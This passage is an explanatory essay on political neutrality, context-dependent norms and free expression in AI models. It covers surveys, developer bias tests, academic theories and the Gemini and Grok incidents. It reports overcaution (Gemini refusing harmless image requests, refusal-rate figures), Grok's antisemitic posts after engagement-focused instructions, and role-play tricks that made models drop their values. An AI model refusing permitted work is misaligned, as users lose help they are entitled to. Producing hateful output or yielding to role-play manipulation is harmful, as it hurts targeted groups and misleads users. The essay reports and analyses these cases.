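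The winner on any single issue is also uncertain. About 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, or roughly 90 per side if the sides were equally large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible on this scale, the difference between the two sides has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable.

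On average, partisans' approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than their approval of an argument for their own side. But the drop was 26% among opponents of abortion and 14% among supporters of moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to any mention of the opposing case. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

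On average, participants rated the balanced answer at most 2% less fair than an argument for their own side. People apparently find a one-sided argument about as fair as a balanced one when they agree with it. A developer who asks only users who agree with a model whether it is fair will learn very little, so there is good reason to survey both sides separately.

Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and a language model sorted the comments. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 88% mentioned its respectful, neutral tone, 72% its clarity and 66% its even treatment of both sides. Forty percent praised its impartiality even though it conflicted with their own views, about twice the rate for default answers. Loaded questions lowered approval significantly, especially for default answers.

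Before the survey, Stray had warned that equal approval might reach only 20% on a question as divisive as whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He based this on the *hostile media effect*, the well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Reactions in the survey were milder, and participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers they read. But when they did, 45% complained that the presentation was one-sided, although both sides had paragraphs of the same length.

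Approval also correlated with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again, so Stray and colleagues think a balanced model could attract many partisan users. However, participants were paid to rate a single short answer to someone else's question. They never had to choose between a balanced model and one that consistently agreed with them.

### False balance and the choice of sides

An answer that gives two views equal space may suggest that the evidence supports them equally. Stray and colleagues avoid much of this problem by studying disputes about values, asking about carbon taxes, for example, rather than whether the climate is changing. They also expect the standard to encourage accuracy, because each side will object when an answer misleads readers in the other side's favour. That check would miss an error that pleases both sides or that neither side notices. Stray and colleagues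 leave the effect on accuracy to future research, and they accept that some views, such as incitement to imminent violence, should be excluded.

Stray would have a model's response to fringe beliefs depend on who is asking and why. He thinks a model that hedged every mention of the earth's shape would be tiresome, but that a user who believes the earth is flat should get the best arguments for that view along with the stronger ones against it. If a public decision ever depended on the question, everyone might need to see both sets of arguments. He argues that people deserve equal respect even when their views don't have equal merit, and that factions excluded from democratic debate may turn to force.

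Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues picked two for each issue, which suits a yes-or-no policy question better than a dispute with several parties. They suggest that a developer could instead use proportionally representative clustering, a statistical method. If an answer has room for $k$ views, the method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Even with five, a group smaller than a fifth of the population would have no guarantee of representation. An adversary could also exploit the selection by flooding a model's training data with a view so that it appears more popular than it is.

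Another objection, which critics of formal equality argue, is that treating a dominant group and an oppressed group alike preserves the dominance. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives smaller groups extra weight, that a model which openly favoured the weaker side would lose the stronger side's trust, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The last reply explains why a company might hesitate to decide which side is weaker, but it doesn't show that the two are equally powerful. Stray and colleagues allow that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

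### Degrees of neutrality

Even a model that satisfied this rule would not be strictly neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nothing could be. A commitment to neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. A model also learns from text and ratings that carry their authors' biases. Because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

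These arguments count against a model with no values, which Stray does not propose. He accepts that a model must have moral commitments, and uses "neutrality" to mean the way it handles competing demands from its users. Fisher and colleagues also think partial neutrality is worth pursuing, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight approximations of neutrality: four for a single answer (the output level), three for a model's behaviour across many answers (the system level), and one for all the models people use (the ecosystem level).

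| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | Declining to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Output | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering the question | Can confuse users, and a bare fact may look like an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Makes answers long and risks false balance |
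| Output | Output transparency | Giving a biased answer and labelling the bias | The answer may still influence or harm the user |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating similar requests alike, whoever asks and whichever side they concern | Makes answers generic |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | Reinforces users' existing biases |
| System | System transparency | Publishing a model's known biases | Users may be swayed even when they know of the bias |
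| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many models with different leanings | Users may face contradictory answers or too many choices |

Some of these approximations conflict. A uniformly neutral model gives a socialist and a libertarian the same answer about rent control, whereas a reflectively neutral one gives each of them an answer they will like. The view that one model can serve everyone relies mainly on reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality. Stray is wary of relying on a diversity of models, because people might choose the ones that agree with them.

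The right approximation also depends on the question. A user who asks where to vote needs a plain answer, not several perspectives. Fisher and colleagues tested this on models from around the end of 2024. They wrote 48 questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the question in 17% of cases and offered several viewpoints in another 69%, which is false balance if one accepts that basic rights are not open to dispute. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o gave a range of views, as the researchers wanted, 99% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 21% of cases. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

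### Developers' policies and tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies on political even-handedness. They have a commercial reason as well as a moral one, since in July 2025 the White House began requiring "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually provide one that the view's supporters would recognise as their own. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on written traits that include answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. These standards apply to Anthropic's own products, and businesses that build on Claude can choose differently.

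Anthropic has applied the policy to a dispute involving the company itself. In June 2026 it suspended two models to comply with US export controls, and in a later system prompt it instructed Claude to describe those controls fairly and accurately without offering personal opinions.

OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default and leaving the user in control. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's political views, amplifying them, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully without being asked, and refusing political questions without a good reason.

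To measure Claude's even-handedness, Anthropic's researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposing perspectives, such as one argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican. Besides arguments and essays, the tasks include stories and humour, so the method could detect a model that jokes about vicars but not about imams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair and marked a model down if it gave one side three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points.

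In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as roughly equal. The test conditions were also not quite the same, because the Claude models had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

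Anthropic separately measured how often each model acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. (Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it later that month.) A model can score well on even-handedness while giving only one side in most of its answers, as long as it argues equally well for either. Arguing either side equally well is steerable pluralism, whereas the balanced answers in the survey by Stray and colleagues were a form of Overton pluralism.

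Scores on Anthropic's test have since stayed high. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test can still reveal an obviously lopsided model, but it can no longer separate the best ones, because most leading models score above 90%. Anthropic has asked three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to help review how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

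OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic ranged from charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal ones had the largest effect. Stray and colleagues, who used human ratings, also found that charged questions were harder to answer well.

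OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including those to requests for recipes or code. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, up to a tenth of the political answers could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct.

### Who grades the answers

Both companies used their own language models as graders. Anthropic checked for favouritism by having other models grade some of the answers. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. The choice of grader still affected the lowest score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex,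 while Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

High agreement means that the graders apply the instructions consistently, but liberals and conservatives might still reject the verdicts, because models from different companies may share the same slant. OpenAI's grader found little bias in GPT-5, but among the default answers in the human survey, those from the later GPT-5.4 had the widest gap between the sides, at 0.12. Llama Maverick, by far the weakest model on Anthropic's test, had a slightly narrower gap than GPT-5.4. These comparisons are rough because the model versions and instructions differed, but they suggest that a model can treat opposing requests alike and still give ordinary answers that one side likes better.

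Human judgement can help correct this. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. The balanced answers in the survey by Stray and colleagues also came from instructions alone. GPT-5.4 wrote both those answers and the lopsided default ones, so it could already write answers that both sides rated about equally.

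Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. Anthropic's test concentrates on current American politics, and OpenAI's covers American English, although the company says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Stray and colleagues meant their definition to work for any dispute, but have tested it only on American issues and participants. Disputes between countries may be harder. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who asked language models which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to and got different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani. He thinks all users should get the same answer but doesn't say what it should be.

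## The view that output rules should depend on context and community

Stray would give everyone the same answer about Nagorno-Karabakh. Supporters of a third position doubt that one set of rules can suit everybody, because people follow different rules in different places. A surgeon may joke about death in the staff room but never in front of a patient's family. On this view, *output norms*, the written or unwritten rules about what a model may say and how, should also vary with the setting.

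Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, make the fullest case for this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They first explain how people learn what is appropriate, then ask what a model would need in order to do the same.

### How people learn what is appropriate

Leibo and colleagues follow the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who think people act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? Economists, by contrast, often describe people as choosing whatever best satisfies their preferences. In Leibo and colleagues' account, the brain works rather like a language model, using memories of past situations to produce a likely continuation of the present one. For example, people lower their voices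 indoors without thinking about it.

Some of what they continue is *convention*, a pattern that people repeat because others have done so before. Red and green are conventional at Christmas, and other colours would have served as well. A carpenter's joint is different if carpenters repeat it because it holds. Leibo and colleagues express the difference with a thought experiment about editing memories. Let $p(a\mid o,m)$ be the probability that a person with memories $m$ does $a$ on observing $o$. Now replace every memory of someone doing $a$ in that situation with a memory of them doing $a'$, and call the result $m'$. In slightly simplified notation, the person is sensitive to convention if

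$$p(a\mid o,m')<p(a\mid o,m)\quad\text{and}\quad p(a\mid o,m')<p(a'\mid o,m')$$

If all your memories of people saying "hello" became memories of people saying "duck duck duck", you would greet people with "duck duck duck". The more of these memories change, the more likely the new behaviour becomes, so one person can't change a convention but a determined minority sometimes can. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, whole groups switched to a minority's convention once the minority passed about a quarter of the group.

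Leibo and colleagues use conventions to explain what people do, and add *sanctions* to explain what people think they should do. Sanctions are words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. A sanction can be as mild as a reminder or as severe as the loss of a job, and it need not reach its target. For example, when someone complains to friends about the president's conduct, the friends learn what their circle expects of presidents, even though the president never hears the complaint. In the formal model, adding a memory of disapproval makes the behaviour disapproved of less likely. A behaviour becomes a *norm* when strangers throughout a society conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative. Disapproval is also learned, so newcomers pick up both the rule and the habit of criticising those who break it.

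Research on the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya, illustrates the difference between breaking a norm and doing badly. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told them stories about warriors who had contributed little to a raid. Listeners were more willing to criticise a warrior, or refuse to lend him an animal, if he was a coward than if he was unskilled.

What is appropriate depends on the situation, people's roles and their culture, because approval depends on who is present and what they are used to. A man may joke about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily offends him. A norm can also be arbitrary and still matter just as much to the people who hold it. In seventeenth-century Russia, religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than switch from two fingers to three when crossing themselves.

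Conduct that a community considers appropriate can still be wrong, so a model that followed local norms perfectly could behave badly. Leibo and colleagues point out that slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate, and that office norms in their own culture still push thankless tasks onto women.

The theory organises findings from psychology and anthropology, but its claims that populations keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them are conjectures. Leibo and colleagues do not test the theory against a rival account based on preferences. The proposals for AI depend less on these details than on the fact that norms differ between settings, which few people would dispute.

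### Two icons, one model

Suppose a phone has two icons, labelled "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant", that open the same model, which can do either job. Leibo and colleagues argue that the choice of icon still matters, because a user who presses the comedy icon accepts the norms of comedy. A user who asks the comedy app for help with a printer and gets a rude joke has little to complain about.

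In this example, the model has the same abilities in both apps, but what is appropriate for it to say differs. If that is right, much of the conflict between capable and inoffensive output comes from applying one rule everywhere. A developer who can't tell which setting a user is in has to design for the stricter one. Leibo and colleagues predict that this will produce a "lowest common denominator" model that tries to please every audience and pleases none. They accept that a corporate tone makes sense for a product that speaks for a corporation, but they think it wastes much of what a model could do elsewhere, though they do not measure how much.

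Leibo and colleagues also think that enforced neutrality may backfire. Writing in late 2024, they knew of no evidence that neutral chatbots make users less polarised, and they noted anecdotally that users grew angry online when a bot refused to take a side. The later survey by Stray and colleagues suggests that a single standard can do better than Leibo and colleagues expected, at least on American policy disputes.

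Leibo and colleagues instead propose a family of models, in which a company supplies a general base model and app developers and communities adapt copies of it. A comedy app for a religiously conservative country would differ from one for a secular country, and both would differ from an assistant for kindergarten teachers. Rules that people can state, such as a ban on obscenity, can go into the system prompt. Other norms are hard to put into words. Most people know when a stranger is standing too close, for example, but few could give the correct distance. A model has to learn these norms through further training, and Leibo and colleagues propose training it on the same signals that teach people. It could detect disapproval in a user's reply or decision to leave the conversation, and keep adjusting as the community's norms changed.

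Individuals have little reason to put in the effort that kind of training takes. Everyone on a forum benefits from a well-behaved bot, including those who never correct it, so most may leave the correcting to others. The people who do correct it could then shape how it behaves for everyone else.

### The patchwork quilt

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a broader argument about AI safety and ethics. The six researchers, five of whom also worked on the earlier paper, state that the opinions are their own and not Google DeepMind's. They object to what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They find it in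 much writing on AI alignment, especially in the rationalist tradition associated with the online forum LessWrong. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should act on *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together.

The word "axiom" is an analogy to geometry. Euclid assumed that exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point not on it, and mathematicians later built consistent geometries without that assumption. Leibo and colleagues propose to drop the assumption of convergence from AI ethics in the same way. They treat convergence as an empirical question and don't claim to prove it impossible. They observe that many disagreements survive education and long reflection, and prefer to design for a world in which people keep disagreeing. Their argument assumes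 less than Berlin's, which required real goods to conflict.

Leibo and colleagues give a further reason to distrust a search for universal values. The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished *thin* morality, a few principles that many cultures share, from the *thick* morality of a particular culture, with its own ideas of honour, piety or good manners. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can't easily tell the two apart in their own culture, because their neighbours react to a breach of either in the same way. A developer who tries to build in only the thin part will probably include some local customs by mistake.

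Leibo and colleagues think practical arrangements hold a divided society together. Members of a legislature can detest one another's aims and still pass laws by following its procedures. A litigant obeys a ruling she thinks is wrong because she accepts the court's authority, fears its power, or finds obedience convenient. The philosopher Richard Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt, rather than to "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep". Leibo and colleagues take their paper's title from him and ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

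They propose giving models more information about their setting, letting communities customise the models, and having the models keep learning as norms change. They would also spread authority over the norms across several levels, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom called *polycentric governance*. A user could adjust a personal assistant, while communities and app developers would have more influence within their own domain. The company behind the base model would maintain basic safeguards, and governments would set standards for the technology and for the other bodies that govern it.

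Spreading authority in this way doesn't stop one community's norms from affecting outsiders, and somebody has to settle the resulting disputes. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that lobby for rules that bind everybody.

### Where values come from

Some readers from the rationalist tradition replied that the argument attacks a position they do not hold. They said that rational people can have any values at all and need not agree on them. In their view, coherent extrapolated volition would act only where people's wishes already cohere, and would not create agreement.

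The researchers answered that they reject the very idea of free parameters. In their theory, conventions, norms and institutions shape what individuals want. For example, someone who hears rock at home and goes to rock concerts with friends comes to see themselves as a rock fan, and then chooses rock. Since everyone belongs to a culture, anyone trying to find where humanity's wishes cohere will judge coherence by their own culture's standards. To people from other cultures, the result may look like imposed agreement.

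This reply is stronger against attempts to carry out Yudkowsky's proposal than against the proposal itself, as the researchers more or less conceded. The claim about preferences also does not show that they will stay divided, since institutions that shape what people want could also bring them closer together. One reader said that biology also matters. The researchers responded that every theory leaves something out and that theirs should be judged by its usefulness.

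If norms shape preferences, a model that adapts to a community's approval also influences what the community approves of. Its designers therefore can't treat users' reactions as an independent test of whether the model has the right norms.

Another reader thought the discussion was trivial compared with the danger of superhuman AI because it seemed to be about making chatbots polite. The researchers replied that rudeness is only the most common form of inappropriate behaviour today, and that the possible damage will grow as people hand over more decisions to AI.

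### A liberal argument for moral variety

Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reaches a similar conclusion from political liberalism. In *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), he starts from Berlin's claim that goods conflict and concludes that any attempt to enforce one moral framework ends in coercion. A liberal state may have to permit or restrict abortion, but it leaves citizens free to say that the law is wrong. Lehrer wants the law to treat AI the same way, controlling what systems do but otherwise leaving general-purpose models free to differ, even by expressing ideas that reasonable people find deeply offensive.

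Lehrer wants stricter rules for specialised work, modelled on those of the professions. Medical ethics requires a doctor to admit a mistake, while the doctor's lawyer may have a duty to advise silence. Both codes are valid because they apply to different jobs. A system that operates on patients or conducts litigation without supervision should follow the code of its field and hold some form of licence, though not necessarily from the government.

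Lehrer objects to general frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act only when they become compulsory for everyone, because he thinks they then stop the experiments that could lead to better judgement. This objection is more convincing against a compulsory moral code than against a ban on particular dangerous uses, and Lehrer accepts narrow rules against specific harms.

He also argues that variety is safer, because if every system shared the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them. This advantage depends on real differences between the models. Under Leibo and colleagues' plan, a comedy app and a classroom assistant may be copies of one base model, so they could behave differently and still share a serious flaw.

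### Layers and tiers in existing products

Commercial products already have much of this structure. Anthropic layers instructions, much as OpenAI does with its order of authority. Under Claude's constitution, a business can loosen or tighten the model's defaults within Anthropic's limits and decide how much its users may change. A user can ask for crude language or harsh feedback unless the business has ruled it out. The business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not make it work against them, so Claude should still direct someone in danger to the emergency services regardless of the system prompt.

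Under layered rules, the model must still judge what people tell it. With access tiers, the company makes part of that judgement when it sells access. In September 2026 Anthropic offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Companies use safeguards mainly to prevent harm, so this is better evidence that they will vary rules by customer than that they will vary them to suit different tastes.

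Religious assistants follow community norms more closely. Lehrer describes Magisterium AI, which answers from Catholic teaching and declines to speculate beyond it, even on questions that divide the Church. Rebbe.io, a Jewish assistant, discusses dietary law in great detail but won't recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would mix legal judgement with personal preference. Both do less than a general model, but that restraint is part of serving a user who wants only the tradition's own answer.

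### What a model can know about its setting

A chatbot has little information about who its user is, why they are asking or who else is in the room unless someone supplies it. Leibo and colleagues suggest adding the user's region, the type of app, the day's news and local holidays to the prompt. Other facts, such as the user's age, race and whether they are in a library or a casino, would help more but are sensitive. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which automated systems gave high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens because the posts contained words that are affectionate among friends but insulting elsewhere. Content filters and human moderators also flag African American English as offensive more often than other English. Knowing who is speaking could prevent both mistakes, but a system with that information could also invade people's privacy or learn to discriminate.

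Offering many apps with different output rules might reduce the need for a model to hold information about its users. People who open a comedy app have already shown what they want. But the choice of app does not identify the user, so a fourteen-year-old can open one meant for adults. Output can also spread beyond the setting where it was acceptable, as when a comedian's jokes about clergy reach the clergy.

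Users can also lie. Leibo and colleagues noted in 2024 that users could often get a model to drop its values just by describing a different character for it to play. They expect better knowledge of the setting to make such tricks harder. That seems right when the information comes from a source the user doesn't control, such as a hospital's login system, but much less so when the user types it. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more than requests for extra caution. It can give someone more latitude on medication doses if there is good evidence that they are a doctor, while remembering that people pretend to be doctors. As a result, an honest nurse who can't prove her job may get less help than she should.

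### Dissenters, neighbours and leaving

Letting communities choose their own norms requires identifying the communities. One person may be a Catholic, a nurse and a trade unionist, and those groups may disagree about how to discuss abortion or a strike. Leibo and colleagues welcome such mixed identities, which they think make conflict milder, but they don't say which group's model a developer should give the nurse. If the choice depends on the app, she gets Catholic norms from one product and hospital norms from another, which suits her as long as each question clearly falls under one set of norms.

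Communities also contain people who disagree with their rules. Leibo and colleagues hope that such people will move to a group they prefer, much as residents in the economist Charles Tiebout's model choose between towns by their public services. Competition for members could then reward well-run communities, since few people would join one that discriminates. They admit that this may not happen, because people with close ties to a community may find it too hard to leave. A teenager who doubts her congregation's teaching can hardly leave it, and an assistant tuned to the congregation's approval may be least useful to her when she most wants another opinion. The majority problem in ordinary RLHF can therefore recur within each community.

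Separating groups does not guarantee peace between them either. Leibo and colleagues observe that some users will be outraged that an app with other norms exists. They think a society can fairly easily tolerate one eccentric with a foul-mouthed assistant. Getting larger groups to tolerate a whole subgroup they consider unacceptable is much harder, and giving each person a customised model does not solve that problem.

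They stop short of recommending full customisation for companion chatbots. They describe a man who began exchanging racist memes with a friend as a joke and, within about six months, came to mean them. A companion that mirrored its only user could have the same effect as the friend. They therefore suggest that companions should also represent the norms of the wider society, and mildly object when a user breaks them.

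### The limits common to all

Every version of this position keeps some rules that no community can change, but its supporters disagree about where those rules should come from. Leibo and colleagues raise the case of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say that whether the company behind the base model should prevent this, or would be abusing its power by doing so, depends on the circumstances and the law. They suggest involving the affected communities in writing a policy and expect the problem to occupy people for a long time.

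Lehrer would let the law set the limits on output. One advantage is that citizens in a democracy can change the law. But Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and legal in the United States, so a model sold in both countries would need two sets of limits. In China, where the law demands "core socialist values", relying on it would produce the single moral standard that Lehrer wants to avoid.

In their later paper, Leibo and colleagues deny that their approach permits everything. They argue that diverse societies depend on shared procedures and on condemning some extreme acts, such as war crimes, and that people can defend these rules as necessary for living together without calling them timeless truths. One critic found this too weak, because some practices are atrocities even where a community considers them essential to its way of life. The worry is reasonable, because a rule meant to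 prevent destabilising conflict gives less protection to victims whose mistreatment causes no wider conflict.

Whoever sets the limits also decides which options communities can choose from. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* takes its name from the Amish, who consider whether each new technology would fit their way of life before adopting it. Different Amish communities reach different decisions. The essay quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that power lies with the people who determine the alternatives, since everyone else only chooses among them.

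The essay applies this to a project by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which had funding from OpenAI. A chatbot interviewed about 500 people on how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It condensed each person's reasons into a short statement of a value, and participants then voted on which value was wiser in a particular context. Of the participants, 89% agreed that the process had represented their value fairly, even if another had won. The result was a single model whose priorities changed with the context.

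In a demonstration, a father told the model that his son hated taking Ritalin and was bored at school. The model asked about the boy's reasons, suggested talking to the doctor, and asked what a good day at school would look like. An essay in The New Atlantis doubts that the model would ever have advised taking the boy out of school, as another father might, because OpenAI would not risk the criticism. The essay doesn't test this claim, but if it is right, a community that believes in home schooling could customise such a model to give that advice only if the company allowed it.

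## The view that truth and free expression should come before avoiding offence

People who hold the fourth position want a model to tell users what is true and help them express their own opinions, even if somebody takes offence. They think fear of criticism is a poor reason for a company to stop its model from suggesting home schooling, for example. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, built its public identity on this view. In 2025 the Trump administration made a version of it a condition for selling AI to the federal government.

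### Why offence is a poor guide

Different audiences take offence at different statements, but this does not affect which statements are true. The earth is about 4.5 billion years old, for example, even though this offends some religious believers. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that people take offence whenever an attack on their opinions is "telling and powerful". If he was right, a rule against offence will tend to exclude good arguments more often than weak ones. Mill also argued that a silenced opinion may be true or partly true, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them.

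A model that avoids offence also withholds answers people need. A content moderator may have to know what a slur means, and a history teacher may want a typical passage of Nazi propaganda to analyse in class. A widow may ask whether her husband's herbal cancer treatment could have worked. Each answer could upset somebody, but in the first two cases that person is not part of the conversation and may not exist, while a refusal would certainly deprive the user of a needed answer.

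The remaining argument concerns the power that rules against offence give to AI companies. To write such a rule, a developer must decide whose feelings count, and that decision makes some opinions easier to express than others. A few companies make these decisions for hundreds of millions of people who use models to look up facts and draft letters, whereas a newspaper editor makes them only for one paper's readers. People who approve of the current rule may also distrust whoever writes the next one.

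Musk said in April 2023 that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". When xAI introduced Grok that November, it promised a model that would answer "spicy questions" most other systems rejected and would be useful to people of all political views. The company wanted to give users this freedom "subject to the law", which is roughly the limit Lehrer would set.

These arguments show that offence is not evidence against a statement, but it is not evidence for one either. A developer who tells a model to seek out shocking claims is still using the audience's reaction as a guide. Some requests, such as the one for five jokes about clergy, have no true answer, so supporters have to rely on free expression there. Even Mill limited free expression. He thought a person should be free to write in the press that corn dealers starve the poor, but not to say so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's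 house.

### Google's image generator

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini began producing pictures of people that were plainly wrong. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, popes or the American founders received people of various races, and sometimes women where there had been only men. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google turned off the generation of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the failure in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.*

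Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which led to the false pictures. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

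Google promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it. In late August 2024, it began bringing the feature back with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users in English. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

The case shows that a developer can make output less accurate by applying an inclusive default where it contradicts the facts. Such a default can also cause the offence it is meant to prevent, since many people found the pictures insulting. But the case does not show that inclusive output is generally less accurate. There is no correct ethnicity for "a person walking a dog", and a generator that drew every doctor as a white man would also misrepresent the world. The case also doesn't show how common the errors were, because Raghavan did not publish a rate.

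Trump's executive order on AI uses the same incident as an example, without naming Google. It says the model was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". Both accounts attribute the errors to tuning for diversity. They differ on whether Google knowingly gave up accuracy or failed to foresee a conflict, and the pictures alone can't settle that.

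### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok replies publicly to users who mention its account on X, Musk's social network. In early July 2025 xAI told Grok, in a new line of the account's published system prompt, not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July the account posted a series of antisemitic replies in which it praised Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism, and called itself "MechaHitler".

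xAI deleted posts, removed the line and said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July the company apologised on X and gave a fuller explanation. It blamed an update to the code around the model, which had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. By removing instructions one at a time and observing the results, xAI's engineers identified three that mattered most:

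- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply just like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to prioritise engaging the user over its other values and to repeat the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system and said it would publish the new prompt. It stressed the underlying language model was not the cause.

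The line about politically incorrect claims came before the posts, but xAI did not list it as a cause. It did list a similar instruction about offending people. Neither instruction told Grok to say anything false, and the first required good evidence. The case shows that permission to offend does not make a model truthful, even when that permission is conditional on evidence. The model still has to judge which claims are well substantiated, and Grok judged this very badly.

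The case is weaker evidence against truth-seeking itself. Two of the three instructions told Grok to match users' tone and keep them engaged, which has nothing to do with truth and may work against it. A model told only to report facts bluntly might have behaved differently. xAI did not publish its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed. The setting also mattered, because Grok was replying in public threads where other people had already posted extremist remarks. This is closer to Mill's example of addressing a mob than to his example of publishing in a newspaper.

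### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok's posts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). According to the order, Americans will rely on AI to learn and find information, so they need reliable output, and a developer who builds an ideology into a model can distort that output. The order treats DEI as the worst such ideology and defines it broadly, to include both the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), likewise presents the order as protection against bias that makes AI output less accurate.

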